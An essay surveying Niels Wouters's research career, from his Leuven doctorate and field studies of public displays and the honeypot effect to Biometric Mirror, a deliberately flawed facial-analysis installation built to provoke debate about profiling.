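# Niels Wouters: his research from public displays to the ethics of facial analysis

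## Training and career, from Leuven to Melbourne

Niels Wouters is a researcher in human-computer interaction (HCI), the study and design of how people use and respond to computer systems. He took his doctorate at KU Leuven in Belgium with a thesis on digital media in streets and buildings, moved to the University of Melbourne, and later went into design consulting. He is best known for Biometric Mirror, a 2018 installation that rated people's character from a photograph. Its ratings were deliberately inaccurate, to make people doubt such systems. Before that, he spent some years studying why people stop at screens in public places and how the screens affect those places.

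A few terms recur in his work. *Media architecture* means digital media, such as screens, light or sound, that form part of buildings and public space. A *public display* is a screen that passers-by can see and sometimes operate. In a *field study*, researchers watch people use a system in an everyday place, such as a street or a foyer, rather than a laboratory; HCI papers usually call this "in the wild" research. *Facial recognition* is software that identifies a person, or checks their identity, from their face, as when a phone unlocks for its owner. *Facial analysis* is software that infers traits such as age, emotion or character from a face. People often confuse the two. Biometric Mirror did facial analysis, but *The man inside the mirror*, an interview with Wouters that the chemical company BASF published while the work was on show, describes its software as facial recognition.

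### The doctorate in Leuven

Wouters came to HCI from architecture. He holds degrees in architectural design, computer science and HCI, and his doctorate is formally in architectural engineering, according to *Niels Wouters*, a biography from the 2020 season of MPavilion, a Melbourne programme of design events. Transitions Film Festival listed the same qualifications when he spoke there. At some point in these years he also mentored technology start-ups on their digital strategy. *Future proofing galleries* (2018), SensiLab's notice for a talk he gave at Monash University, says only that this was "in a previous life".

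Wouters's doctoral project ran from 15 November 2011 to 3 November 2016, according to his entry in the Flemish research register (researchportal.be, *Niels Wouters*). The entry places him in KU Leuven's Architecture and Design division and lists architectural engineering first among his disciplines. He worked with Andrew Vande Moere, a Leuven researcher who co-wrote nearly every paper Wouters published in those years, beginning with one on the role of context in media architecture for a 2012 symposium in Porto. Vande Moere's own entry on researchportal.be records a project on making media architecture more sociable, funded by the Flemish research foundation FWO from 2011 to 2014. Wouters started his doctorate about ten months into that project, on a closely related theme. One probably influenced the other, though the register lists the doctorate as funded from the university's own budget,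 not the FWO grant.

According to its abstract on researchportal.be, *Contextualizing Media Architecture* starts from the observation that most media architecture serves commerce, art or entertainment. Wouters thought it could matter more to the people who live around it and to the building that carries it, but designers knew little about how to fit it to a particular place. He designed systems, installed them where people would come across them, and studied what happened, combining methods from architecture, participatory design (in which future users help to make the thing) and HCI. The work includes four case studies: displays run by households, neighbourhood screens, an inquiry into what draws people to interactive systems, and an installation that linked local residents with refugees. Wouters concluded that media architecture becomes relevant to its context when several interested groups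 can work on the design, the content draws on local identity, the design itself invites people to engage, and the whole suits the architecture around it. The last condition reflects his training, and he returned to it in a separate 2016 paper on the architectural quality of media architecture.

Wouters told BASF that as an architect he had always cared how people behave in spaces, and that during his doctorate he noticed technology "starting to control" human interactions while the public hardly debated privacy, data security or mass surveillance. He gave this account in retrospect in 2018, while Biometric Mirror was on display. His concern may well date from Leuven, but his papers from those years have titles about displays, participation, place and engagement, and none about surveillance. His first paper on facial analysis came out in 2019.

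The csauthors bibliography *Niels Wouters* lists 22 papers from 2012 to 2025, but four of them are almost certainly by another Niels Wouters who also worked at KU Leuven. These four concern multispectral or hyperspectral imaging, which records light in many narrow bands, and most of them use it to inspect crops such as pears and maize. *Multispectral detection of floral buds for automated thinning of pear*, by Wouters, De Ketelaere and colleagues, gives the first author's address as the Department of Biosystems, not Architecture. The imaging papers share no co-author with the papers on displays. The researchportal.be entry *Wouter Saeys*, for a researcher in the Leuven biosystems group, also includes a 2024 paper with a Niels Wouters on bruises in plums, published long after the HCI researcher had left for Australia. The other eighteen papers on the csauthors list are about displays, buildings,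 faces and games.

### SocialNUI and the work with Frank Vetere

Wouters's first joint paper with the Melbourne group appeared in 2015, a year before he finished his doctorate. *Everybody Dance Now*, presented at the Australian HCI conference OzCHI, examines the tension between taking part and performing in interactive installations. Rankdblp's *Niels Wouters* lists its authors as Sarah Webber, Mitchell Harrop, John Downs, Travis Cox, Wouters and Vande Moere. The entry on researchportal.be names only Wouters and Vande Moere. Other entries there also omit outside co-authors, so the remaining four were presumably not Leuven staff. All four wrote with Wouters again in 2016, joined by Frank Vetere, who ran the Melbourne research centre that Wouters later joined. The collaboration therefore began by 2015, but the joint papers don't show when he moved. He remained a member of his Leuven division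 until 17 November 2016.

The centre was the Microsoft Research Centre for Social Natural User Interfaces (SocialNUI). In *Australia becomes home to ground-breaking research centre*, Pip Marlow (2013), then managing director of Microsoft Australia, announced its opening on 4 December 2013 as a three-year, A$8 million partnership between Microsoft, the University of Melbourne and the Victorian government. The three partners shared the cost, according to The Conversation's *Microsoft partners with university but industry collaboration still weak*.

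People operate a natural user interface by voice, gesture, gaze, body movement or touch. The best-known example in 2013 was Microsoft's own Kinect, a motion sensor for the Xbox games console. The word "social" in the centre's name shifted the focus from one person commanding one machine to people using such machines to interact with each other. In Microsoft's *Getting social down under, NUI style*, Tony Hey, a vice president at Microsoft Research, set out a broad programme covering homes and workplaces, museums and events, classrooms and online courses, and health care. By April 2015 the programme had narrowed to four domains: the home, public spaces, education and health. Wouters's experience with screens in streets fitted the public spaces domain almost exactly.

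Microsoft partly funded the centre and had a stake in its results, since it sold products in the field. Hey expected the centre to test interface technologies from Microsoft Research and to send Melbourne doctoral students to the company as interns. The university's recruiting notice, which the International Society for Presence Research's *Four Research Fellows at Microsoft Research Centre in Social Natural User Interfaces* (2015) reprinted, called it an autonomous research centre within the Department of Computing and Information Systems, which could be true despite Microsoft's involvement.

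The centre grew more slowly than its launch publicity implied. Microsoft promised 28 dedicated positions in December 2013, but sixteen months later the centre was still recruiting, with a research team of "more than 20" planned over the following three years. It also outlasted its first three-year term, which would have ended in December 2016 if counted from the launch. The fellowships advertised in 2015 ran to the end of 2017, and SensiLab introduced Wouters as a postdoctoral research fellow at SocialNUI in September 2018. He may have filled one of the four fellowships advertised in 2015, but the notice names no candidates and he had more than a year of his doctorate left at the time. By 2020 his biographies placed him in the university's Interaction Design Lab or its HCI group and no longer mentioned SocialNUI. Perhaps the centre had wound down by then, or he had moved within the university.

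Vetere connects all these addresses because he directed SocialNUI and also led the Interaction Design Lab, according to MPavilion's *Frank Vetere*, a biography from its 2017 season. His interests include social computing, natural user interfaces and technology for ageing well, and he uses both field studies and laboratory experiments. He and Wouters published four papers together. The table takes the titles from csauthors and the author lists from rankdblp.

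| Year | Paper | Conference | Other authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | *Uncovering the Honeypot Effect* | Designing Interactive Systems, Brisbane | Downs, Harrop, Cox, Oliveira, Webber, Vande Moere |
| 2018 | *Media Architecture in Knowledge and Innovation Districts* | Media Architecture Biennale | Hunt, Dziemidowicz, Hiscock |
| 2019 | *Can Mobile Augmented Reality Stimulate a Honeypot Effect?* | CHI, the largest HCI conference | Kelly, Ferdous |
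| 2019 | *Biometric Mirror* | Designing Interactive Systems, San Diego | Kelly, Velloso, Wolf, Ferdous, Newn, Joukhadar |

The honeypot effect, named in two of the titles, is the tendency of people using a public system to draw others to watch, approach and join in. The order of names also gives some indication of Wouters's career, because HCI papers usually list the senior researcher last. Vande Moere is last on the 2016 paper, with Vetere just before him, and Vetere is last on the other three. Wouters continued to work with his Leuven colleagues after he changed cities, publishing another paper with Vande Moere and Sandy Claes in 2018, on media architecture in contested spaces.

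### Science Gallery Melbourne

Alongside the fellowship, Wouters worked for Science Gallery Melbourne, which shows work that combines art and science. In September 2018 he was its digital media advisor, and the gallery was still working out what its building and visits should be like. His SensiLab talk that month was about "future-proofing" the gallery by borrowing from fields that museums seldom look at, including retail, artificial intelligence and mass personalization (fitting a service to each of many visitors). He also presented the gallery as a place where academics could do research with artists, companies and the public.

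By February 2020 he was Head of Research and Emerging Practice there and still a research fellow at the university, according to Australian Science Communicators' *Niels Wouters* (2020), which introduced him to a conference in Melbourne. Biographies from this period describe him, in the language of mission statements, as promoting "collisions" between arts and science and wanting to democratize technology. His projects give a better idea of the job. Biometric Mirror went on show in the gallery's exhibition *Perfection* in 2018. He also managed the concept design and development of The Digital Bricks, a media façade (an outer wall of a building that doubles as a display).

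Humanitix's *The Library* (2024), a notice for a talk by Wouters, calls the Digital Bricks façade the largest in the Southern Hemisphere. *Dr Niels Wouters*, his author page in the university's magazine Pursuit, calls it the highest-resolution interactive display in the world. Both descriptions come from people with a reason to promote the work. More important for his career, the façade took him back to the subject of his thesis, at the scale of a building and with a client. Pursuit describes it as joining technology and architecture with Australia's Indigenous culture, which recalls the thesis's condition that content should have roots in local identity. Of two related papers from 2021, one argues for First Peoples-led programmes on very large urban screens, and the other models the benefits of media architecture so that a developer could justify paying for it.

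### Paper Giant and the end of the record

Wouters left the university for Paper Giant, a strategic design consultancy, around the middle of 2021, though no announcement gives the exact date. *What if Melbourne was a giant Dungeons and Dragons game?* (Rogerson and Wouters, 2021), which introduced a prototype that builds a game character from the player's face, still listed him as a Melbourne academic on 18 May 2021. *The Potential for Facial Biometrics in Role-Playing Games* (Wouters, Rogerson and Hu, 2021) also gave a university address. MPavilion then introduced him as a senior design researcher at Paper Giant for its 2021 season. Humanitix wrote in October 2024 that he had "recently" been there for more than three years, which puts his arrival no later than about September 2021. Academics often keep an old affiliation on a paper after changing jobs, so he could have started a little before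 May.

Wouters's work stayed broadly similar when he changed employers. MPavilion credited him with over nine years of experience in user research, digital strategy, placemaking and design, a figure that includes his academic work from roughly the start of his doctorate. It also described him as an advocate of a more participatory and inclusive technology ethics. Humanitix gives his later title as research Principal, with a team that completed more than 25 client projects. It calls his speciality complex ethnographic research, which means learning how people live or work by spending time with them and talking to them. Its examples are far removed from art installations: government responses to substance abuse, opportunities for new technology in law enforcement, services in aged care and community health, and user tests of public transport fare validators. The notice names no clients and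 reports no results, so these projects are harder to assess than the published studies.

Humanitix also inflates or simplifies some of his earlier titles. It lists him as a Senior Research Fellow at Melbourne and a Digital Media Specialist at the gallery, while the notices from 2018 and 2020 list him as a research fellow, digital media advisor and then head of research. He may have been promoted late in his time at the university, but the older notices are better evidence for the years they cover.

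"Recently" implies that he had left Paper Giant by the time of the talk on 8 October 2024. Humanitix called him a researcher and designer but named no new employer, and no later post appears in the public record. In 2025 he was the third author, after Melissa Rogerson and Sasha Soraine, of a paper on making Dungeons and Dragons characters with facial recognition.

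## Field studies of screens and installations in public places

Wouters used the four case studies in his doctorate to test whether media architecture could do more for the people who live around it. In two of them, OpenWindow and StreetTalk, he put small displays on people's houses. Encounters turned movement into image and sound at an outdoor festival, and Stories of Exile connected local residents with refugees.

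### Displays on people's houses

A central authority usually decides what a public screen shows. In *OpenWindow* (2013), Wouters, Jonathan Huyghe and Vande Moere instead invited three households to provide the content for small displays behind their street-side windows, and studied the households and their neighbours for three weeks. The displays gave people one more occasion to talk to each other, and the researchers concluded that this can influence social cohesion in the immediate surroundings. They also noticed that the effect can depend on existing social, cultural or linguistic problems.

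In the thesis summary on researchportal.be, Wouters made a stronger claim, that the study demonstrated a positive influence on social cohesion. The 2013 wording is safer because, with only three houses, it is hard to separate the effect of the displays from the habits of those households or the novelty of having researchers and new equipment in the street.

In *StreetTalk* (2014), the same three researchers had residents help design the displays as well as provide their content. The process produced a range of ideas for communication between neighbours, some quite unlike a conventional screen. The team then built three different displays, mounted them on house façades and studied them for eight weeks. They wanted to know whether a display becomes more useful when its design and functions follow its household's preferences, and when people without special skills can easily make content for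 it. On its project page, *Interactive Urban Street Interfaces*, KU Leuven calls this content "hyperlocal", meaning that it concerns the immediate neighbourhood.

In his thesis, Wouters concluded from StreetTalk that participatory design widens the range of displays designers consider, and that content by residents has a particular local relevance. The second conclusion is not very surprising, since households writing for their street will tend to write about it. Eight weeks was too short to show whether neighbours would still read the messages after a year. The first conclusion is more useful to designers because it suggests that they use the standard rectangular screen partly out of habit. Other researchers have kept citing the study, most recently in a 2025 paper on BioMingle, a system for interaction between neighbours in Chinese cities.

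In *Investigating the Role of Situated Public Displays and Hyperlocal Content on Place-Making*, Wouters, Claes and Vande Moere (2015) used two case studies to develop advice for designers on place-making, which here means helping a location become somewhere people feel attached to. They recommended that a display should have a mechanism to keep its messages relevant to the neighbourhood and should earn the local community's trust. It should also enrich citizens' experience of the place and let them reflect on what the display means and does. The recommendations are sensible, but two case studies are too few to establish them.

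From his evaluation of Stories of Exile, the least documented of the four, Wouters concluded that media architecture that people help to make can connect a local community with refugees. The thesis summary doesn't include the number of participants or any measure of what changed between the two groups, so this is the weakest evidence in the thesis. He may have drawn on the installation again in his 2018 paper on media architecture in contested spaces.

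### Encounters and the honeypot model

Encounters was much larger. The SocialNUI centre built it with the Victorian College of the Arts for SummerSalt, a festival in Melbourne's arts precinct in January and February 2015. About thirty people worked on it, including composers, dancers, animators and software engineers. Wouters was still a doctoral student in Leuven when he worked on it.

According to the University of Melbourne, the installation consisted of three platforms in front of a large screen. Microsoft Kinect sensors detected people as they entered and set off sounds and lighting. The screen showed a representation of each visitor, which changed when the visitor jumped or came together with others. Three dance students and graduates mingled with the audience, wearing technology that projected their movements in detail. Entry was free, and about 1,200 people visited over four Saturday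 nights.

The team used Encounters to study how the honeypot effect unfolds. A passer-by who stops to watch, then approaches and joins in, becomes one of the people others notice, and those others can then do the same.

Researchers had described these phases, and the zones in front of a display where they happen, well before 2016. In 2003, for example, Harry Brignull and Yvonne Rogers found that people who are paying attention to a display still have to cross a threshold before they use it. KU Leuven's *Uncovering How People Approach Interactive Installations* lists what earlier research had not explained: what prompts people to move from one phase to the next, what drives the honeypot effect apart from watching others, and what keeps it from reinforcing itself. Wouters and seven co-authors addressed these gaps with the Honeypot Model, which describes the routes people take through the space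 over time and what influences them along the way.

The last gap matters because a modest obstacle at one step can make a large difference to the size of the crowd. If ten people start using an installation and each participant draws in 0.5 others on average, the first ten bring in five, who bring in two or three more, and so on, until about twenty people have taken part. If the average is 0.9, the total is about a hundred. Real crowds are less predictable, and a platform eventually fills up.

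The authors asked designers to consider contextual, spatial and social factors, and Encounters has examples of each. People came to a free festival on a summer evening with time to spare, expecting to be entertained. The large screen and the platforms made participants easy to see from a distance. Since the software responded to people coming together, a newcomer could change the experience for everybody else. Some of these features could also hold people back, because the platforms put shy newcomers on show.

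The team based the model on their observations and the installation's interaction logs. The logs continuously record what the system registers, but they can't show why someone stood at the edge for five minutes and then left. An observer can see that person but still has to guess at the reason.

The dancers make the data harder to interpret. They were there to dance with the public, so some of the apparent honeypot effect may have been people stopping to watch a good performance. In *Everybody Dance Now*, Webber, Harrop and colleagues (2015) studied the dancers' role in Encounters through observations and interviews with dancers and participants. They found tensions between staged performance and public participation among both performers and participants. A trained dancer plausibly attracts watchers while making some of them less willing to dance, but a single installation with dancers present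 can't show how much each effect matters. The figure of 1,200 visitors doesn't help, because it leaves out everyone who saw Encounters and walked on.

The Honeypot Model came from one festival, so it also needs testing elsewhere. *Participation patterns of interactive playful museum exhibits* describes such a test of a comparable model, the Participant Journey Map. Its developers built the map from earlier playful interfaces, related research and expert interviews, then checked and refined it against 672 play sessions at six museum exhibits. The Honeypot Model has become a standard reference. *Animated Public Furniture as an Interaction Mediator* (2026), a field study of robotic benches, cites it for the way a few initial users can set off a cascade of collective engagement. Such citations don't test the model, however, and researchers often cite the Honeypot paper only as the source of the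 term.

### Counting viewers on a city square

Encounters gives no rate at which passers-by became participants, but a study from the same year comes closer to providing one. In *Should Public Displays be Interactive?*, Veenstra, Wouters and colleagues (2015) compared two versions of a large temporary display on a central city square. One version played a loop of content, and the other had physical pushbuttons that let people choose content and play games.

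| Version | Passers-by | Viewers | Viewers per 100 passers-by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-interactive | 2,102 | 228 | 10.8 |
| Interactive | 1,676 | 257 | 15.3 |

The last column gives viewers as a share of passers-by. The non-interactive version had 228 viewers among 2,102 passers-by (about 10.8%), and the interactive version had 257 among 1,676 (about 15.3%), a rate about 1.4 times as high. At the non-interactive rate, 1,676 passers-by would have produced about 182 viewers, 75 fewer than the researchers counted.

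The percentages depend on whether the count of passers-by includes the viewers. If it doesn't, viewers made up 9.8% of everyone on the square (228 of 2,330) for the loop and 13.3% (257 of 1,933) for the interactive version, which narrows the gap slightly.

Chance is also an unlikely explanation. If every passer-by had decided independently, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would be roughly 2 to 7 percentage points. The true uncertainty is larger, because people cross squares in pairs and families, and they stop because others have stopped (the honeypot effect).

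The cause of the difference is less clear. The interactive version added games as well as control over the content, so some people may have come for the games rather than the interactivity itself. The number of viewers rose by only 29 while the number of passers-by fell by 426, so much of the higher rate comes from the smaller crowd. Perhaps the interactive version ran at times when fewer people were hurrying through. Veenstra and her co-authors knew that the time of day matters and discussed which content suits which hours.

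They concluded that interactive displays are better at engaging viewers and make city centres livelier and more attractive. The counts support the claim about engagement reasonably well, but the claim about city centres needs other evidence, such as how long people stayed on the square or what they thought of it, because a person can look at a screen without liking the place any better.

This is a common trade-off in field research. In a laboratory, the team could have shown identical content with and without buttons to similar groups of people, but those people would not have been passers-by on their way somewhere else. A field study can show that people stop without being asked, and roughly how many do. It is much worse at isolating why they stop, unless the researchers can switch one feature on and off at random while everything else stays the same.

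### When other people put users off

The honeypot effect suggests that a crowd around a display benefits it. In *They are looking at me!*, Gentile, Khamis and colleagues (2017) studied a different kind of crowd, people who happen to be sitting or standing near a display and have no interest in it. They installed a 32-inch screen with a Kinect sensor in a university building in Palermo, next to benches where students wait for lectures. Users controlled an on-screen figure with their arms to read news, timetables and a campus map. Two researchers coded five days of video.

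Users stayed for an average of 7 seconds when their audience consisted of strangers, 27 seconds when they knew the people on the benches, and 25 seconds when they had no audience. They also stood further from the display when the audience was larger, sat closer to it or looked at them. Some people tried the display when the benches were empty, left, and came back a few minutes later to try again while nobody was watching. Others looked at the display when many people were around but did not stop.

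The researchers recorded only 29 interactions in five days, or about one every two hours, as the display was on for twelve hours a day. Sessions lasted between 1 and 140 seconds, so one very long session could raise the average for a group of ten users by more than ten seconds. The researchers also had to judge from the video who knew whom. The difference between 7 and 27 seconds may well be real, as it fits the other behaviour they saw, but its size is very uncertain.

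Gentile and colleagues cite the Honeypot Model and do not contradict it. The 2016 paper deals mainly with how users influence the people around them, while the Palermo study deals with how those people influence the user. Both influences are present when someone stops to watch, because that person is on the way to joining in but also adds to the user's audience. For an outgoing festival crowd, the attraction of joining in presumably outweighs the effect of being watched, but it may not in a corridor full of strangers waiting for a lecture.

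Wouters looked for a case where the honeypot effect might fail. In *Can Mobile Augmented Reality Stimulate a Honeypot Effect?* (2019), he, Ryan Kelly, Hasan Ferdous and Vetere observed people playing Santa's Lil Helper, a Christmas treasure hunt in central Melbourne. Augmented reality adds digital images to a view of the real surroundings, in this case on a phone. According to the portfolio page *Santa's Lil Helper*, families walked through the city's laneways looking for dozens of hidden markers, which triggered 3D and 360-degree scenes with Santa's crew. The developers made the hunt with the city's events team, IBM and the telecoms company Telstra.

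The researchers identified three factors that may impede the honeypot effect, and in each the game differs sharply from Encounters:

- **Where people are in relation to the game.** Encounters gathered everyone in front of one screen, while the treasure hunt spread its markers over many laneways. A player at a marker may have no passers-by to attract.
- **How visible the play is.** A jumping dancer next to a large screen is obvious from across the street. Someone holding up a phone could be taking a photograph, and only people standing very close can see Santa.
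- **How far the game allows a shared experience.** A passer-by could step onto a platform at Encounters and be part of it at once. It is harder to join a game that is running on a stranger's phone.

The authors wrote only that these factors "may" impede the effect. They had observed one game and did not compare versions with, say, a big screen at each marker. The study usefully complements the 2016 model because it covers a setting where the model's conditions are mostly absent. It also gives designers ideas to try, such as putting part of the game where bystanders can see it.

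### Large screens and who pays for them

Questions of money and control are harder to avoid on very large screens. One of Wouters's two 2021 papers addresses money through the business case for media architecture, and the other addresses control through programmes led by First Peoples, meaning Australia's Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander peoples. The Digital Bricks façade at Science Gallery Melbourne raises both questions.

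Wouters's earlier field studies only partly help with the business case. A developer could use their viewer counts and accounts of how people behave to estimate how much attention a façade will get. But OpenWindow ran for three weeks and StreetTalk for eight, while a façade stays up for years, and people who walk past it every day will get used to it. Much of a façade's value to a neighbourhood, such as a sense of identity, is also hard to express in dollars, and a model that leaves out that value will favour advertising.

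Like OpenWindow, the paper on First Peoples is about who decides what a public screen shows. This matters more on a large façade, because a household that controls a small display in its own window represents only itself, whereas a programme on an institution's building can appear to represent a whole people. That is a good reason for First Peoples to lead the programme, and not just supply images for someone else's design. Viewer counts would be a poor test of whether this works. It would be better to ask the communities concerned whether they recognise themselves in what the screen shows, and whether they can change it if they don't.

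## Biometric Mirror: a flawed face-reading system tested on the public

Biometric Mirror used much the same equipment as Encounters, a large public screen and a Kinect sensor. Wouters and his SocialNUI colleagues were now less interested in how people behave around a screen than in what they think of software that judges them by their faces. They built a working system for people to try and called it a "provocative demonstrator", meaning it was designed to provoke reactions to a technology and debate about it rather than to be useful.

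### How the software rated a face

Wouters, Kelly and colleagues explain in *Biometric Mirror* (2019) that they started from the 10k US Adult Faces Database, a public collection of 10,168 photographs. It includes ratings of 2,222 of these photographs by 1,274 members of the public, who scored strangers' faces from 1 to 10 on qualities such as attractiveness and aggressiveness. Each person rated 26 photographs on average, so each photograph had about 15 raters. The number per person varied widely (a standard deviation of 68), so at least one person must have rated more than 200, and a few enthusiasts probably had a large influence on the scores.

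The team trained a model on the rated photographs with two Microsoft cloud services, Azure Face and Custom Vision. Some scores had too few photographs to learn from, so the researchers reduced the ten-point scale to low, average and high. The finished system displayed age, gender, ethnicity and 11 other attributes: emotion, kindness, happiness, commonness, responsibility, attractiveness, sociability, introversion, aggressiveness, weirdness and emotional stability. The researchers picked those 11 to provoke a response and to make people suspicious of the analysis.

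At best, such a model predicts how strangers would rate a face. In a July 2018 University of Melbourne press release, *Biometric Mirror highlights flaws in artificial intelligence*, Wouters said the system "only calculates the estimated public perception towards facial appearance". If it rates a man as irresponsible, people who score photographs would probably think he looks irresponsible, but they have never met him.

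The model was not very good at predicting even that. Its precision was 58.7%, so when it gave a face a certain label, the raters' label matched about 59 times in 100. Its recall was 53.3%, so it found slightly more than half of the faces the raters had given a particular label. The authors call most of the predictions "close to random", but they give no baseline, so this is hard to check. If the three levels were equally common, guessing would be right a third of the time and the model would be clearly better than chance. But if the raters had put most faces in the middle level, a program that always answered "average" might do as well or better. The authors also don't break the figures down by attribute, though gender is usually much easier to predict from a photograph than supposed weirdness.

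The racial labels were another source of error. The dataset has five, and its percentages exactly match the breakdown of the 2,222 rated photographs: 1,837 Caucasian faces, 221 African, 72 Hispanic, 68 Asian and 24 Middle Eastern. In its current guide, *What is Custom Vision?*, Microsoft recommends starting with about 50 images per label and warns that the service isn't well suited to detecting subtle differences.

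The researchers knowingly accepted the system's flaws. They chose crude data, expected misjudgments and kept the result, but did not insert errors on purpose. A more accurate model would have reproduced the raters' prejudices more closely without revealing anything more about the person in front of the screen.

### One visit, from raised hand to covered eyes

Passers-by first saw their own live image in black and white and were asked whether they wanted to see what computers knew about them. A visitor consented by raising a hand, which the Kinect detected. The picture then narrowed to that visitor's face, beside a sparse blue-and-white page of text that looked like an old computer terminal. After a short briefing on the growing use of facial analysis, the visitor consented again and the system took a single photograph.

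The system displayed age and gender first, three seconds apart. After the person consented again, it showed the other twelve attributes, also at three-second intervals, each with a confidence figure. The attribute with the highest confidence determined which of twelve imagined consequences appeared at the end. Each scenario began with "imagine that" so that nobody would mistake it for a real decision. In the scenario for high aggressiveness, the police received the data and monitored the person's every movement. In the one for high introversion, recruitment agencies ruled the person out for management jobs, and in the one for high weirdness, health professionals urged counselling.

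The confidence figures probably made a very unreliable readout look more scientific than it was. That suited the aim of imitating a commercial product, but it may also have encouraged some of the misplaced trust the researchers later found.

Visitors could stop at any point by covering their eyes or walking away. Either action brought up a closing screen encouraging public debate, then instructions for having session data removed. Wouters and colleagues write that walking away erased all information, but also that they logged users' interaction and analysis data. They don't reconcile the two statements; perhaps only the photograph and the display disappeared. One user asked them to delete a session.

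Once, a bystander ended a user's session by putting her hand in front of the user's face. Wouters and his co-authors call this "interaction hijacking", and they realised that a bystander could also raise a hand to consent on someone else's behalf. This way of ending a session also inspired a Twitter user to write a thread of 25 fictional scenarios in which covering one's eyes, or "wiping", had become the standard way to refuse a camera. In one, people wipe out of habit whenever they enter a shop.

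### Fifty days beside a library

The team first ran a two-week trial among research staff. Two of them raised ethical concerns about the study, which the team attributed to the lack of public information about its purpose and methods. The public version showed the address of a project page on every screen.

The researchers then installed Biometric Mirror next to a library on the university's Parkville campus for 50 days. It probably opened on 23 July 2018, because they had planned two articles for launch day and the University of Melbourne's project page, *Biometric Mirror*, lists both under that date.

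The system recorded 798 interactions, about 16 a day, of which 653 (about 82%) were completed. Of the other 145, 77 stopped at age and 13 at attractiveness. Age was one of the first two attributes shown, so many of the people who stopped there had probably lost interest or had to leave. A wrong age may also have annoyed some of them, but they had not yet seen any judgment of their character. About two-thirds of users had company, which fits the honeypot effect, although friends visiting the library together could also explain this. The software classed 400 users as female and 398 as male, but it may have misclassified some of them.

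Three researchers spent 51 hours on site during the first 21 days and interviewed 40 people for about six minutes each. Most users found the system fun, although the researchers had feared that harsh ratings would upset people. They laughed at their own and their friends' results, and often photographed the readout to compare it. They also thought about consequences. One interviewee said that a person with a "suspicious" face would worry about buying a pressure cooker, and another imagined losing a job offer for looking too aggressive.

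Few people knew how widely such software is used. When the researchers asked for examples, most interviewees thought only of policing and security, and most were comfortable with those uses. They became concerned about profiling only at the end, when the interviewers told them about its use in shops, recruitment and Chinese cities. At least part of their concern therefore came from what the interviewers told them, and a leaflet with the same information might have had the same effect.

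Several interviewees believed the readout. One reasoned that it must be right because computers are better than people at drawing such conclusions. Another denied being an introvert, then said it depended. Most interviewees did not believe the psychological ratings, usually because the ratings clashed with how they saw themselves. A man rated low on responsibility pointed out that he had cared for his disabled brother. People lost trust in the system most often when it got their race wrong. These are good reasons to reject a particular result, but they don't explain why the method fails, and they would give someone no reason to doubt a flattering result that was equally baseless.

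Some of the most useful responses concerned consent. Interviewees noticed that Biometric Mirror had asked for permission several times, whereas people can refuse a shopping centre's cameras only by staying out. One suggested labels at doors and next to cameras to explain what data the cameras capture and why, and an app where people could review and correct that data.

In an article for Pursuit, Wouters and Vetere had described Biometric Mirror as a tool for understanding how attitudes change as people see more of their data. The study could not measure such a change, because nobody asked participants for their views before they used the system and there was no comparison group that, say, read a page about facial analysis instead. The study's conclusion that Biometric Mirror made people recognise the technology's challenges is based on what 40 people said just after using it.

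Some of those people also knew what to expect. The authors mention visitors from outside the university who came after the publicity and praised the study. One of them was among the three interviewees cited for calling the system's logic flawed. A questionnaire before and after would have helped, but it would have spoiled the chance encounter the team wanted to study.

### Recruiters and headlines

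During the 50 days, the researchers counted 155 online media articles in 20 countries and 2,588 social media messages. The team's media metrics provider put the articles' combined readership at about 204 million, but this figure adds up the outlets' audiences and does not show how many people read about the project. The university later raised its estimate to 300 million and wrote as if all these people had been able to try the system.

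Four companies asked about using Biometric Mirror. An overseas supplier of face recognition technology wanted to include it in its products, and three recruitment firms, two local and one overseas, wanted to discuss working together. One of the local firms told the researchers that it hoped to add the algorithm to its existing recruitment process. The researchers turned these proposals down because the algorithm was unreliable.

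The most striking result of the project is that the firms volunteered to use the system, although the details come from a single exchange of emails. The makers had said publicly that the system was inaccurate, and the firms wanted to use it for one of the purposes the makers had warned about in their scenarios.

Wouters and colleagues attribute some of the confusion to press coverage. They write that most media reported the ethical purpose correctly, but some overseas outlets mentioned only an algorithm that reads personality from a photograph. An Australian site also carried a misleading report, ICT Career's *Robo-mirror senses mood*, which presented a mirror that "can assess a person's mood". Springwise's *Interactive experiment exposes AI dangers* described the project's critical purpose but added that the algorithm "accurately identifies" a range of characteristics.

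The university is partly to blame. Its press release opened by announcing, as a world first, a system to "detect and display people's personality traits and physical attractiveness", and ICT Career repeated that wording almost exactly. Wouters's warning that the system was not a tool for psychological analysis came near the end. The gallery that showed the work later advertised a panel discussion as *This Magic Mirror Measures Your Personality Traits, Emotional Stability and Attractiveness*. A recruiter who skimmed these texts could easily miss the project's point. But the authors note that other companies were already scoring job applicants' personalities from video, so a recruiter who understood the project might still have seen it as a potential product.

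### The risk to people it misjudged

The researchers knew that the system could hurt people, especially those whom others already misjudge. They deliberately kept the dataset's binary gender and American racial categories to expose the harm such labels do, and argued that commercial software commonly treats gender as binary too. As precautions, they obtained approval from the university's ethics committee, placed a printed sheet with details of the counselling service next to the screen, and changed the label "emotional instability" to "emotional stability".

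No user complained through the channels on the sheet, but this is weak evidence that nobody was upset, because a person who feels insulted by a screen may leave without complaining. The researchers were present for only a small part of the 50 days and did not contact users afterwards. They believe the risk was no greater than with systems already in use, but concede they may not have fully understood it for vulnerable people. The comparison is also a somewhat weak defence, since the project's premise is that existing systems do harm.

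Wouters and his co-authors expected comments about gender and received none. They suggest that the system's resemblance to real surveillance may have kept away the people who suffer most from profiling. If so, the generally cheerful response is weak evidence of how those people would have reacted, since the data would not include, for example, a transgender visitor who walked past the screen.

A campus also differs from most places with surveillance cameras. Some interviewees said they felt safe because university research has ethical rules. The team chose the campus because it could get permission, interview people and step in if necessary. It expected stronger reactions in a city centre or a station. That seems likely, but stepping in would have been harder there.

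### The installation with Lucy McRae

Biometric Mirror also exists as a work of art, and accounts often confuse the two versions. Science Gallery Melbourne introduced the researchers to Lucy McRae, an artist and film-maker who calls herself a body architect. McRae, Wouters and Nick Smith, another SocialNUI researcher, made an installation for the exhibition *Perfection*, which ran from 12 September to 3 November 2018. Science Gallery's *New insights on AI and amazing public and media engagement* wrongly attributes the campus study's 50 days and press figures to this exhibition.

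The installation was openly theatrical, unlike the campus version, which imitated an ordinary surveillance system. According to Science Gallery Melbourne's *Biometric Mirror*, visitors entered a science-fiction beauty salon, where the software scanned them and produced a "mathematically 'perfect'" version of their face. It based this face on the Marquardt mask, a template of supposedly ideal proportions from a Hollywood plastic surgeon. The campus system rated attractiveness but did not show people an improved version of themselves. The salon therefore shifted attention from how an employer might use a score to who decides what counts as beautiful.

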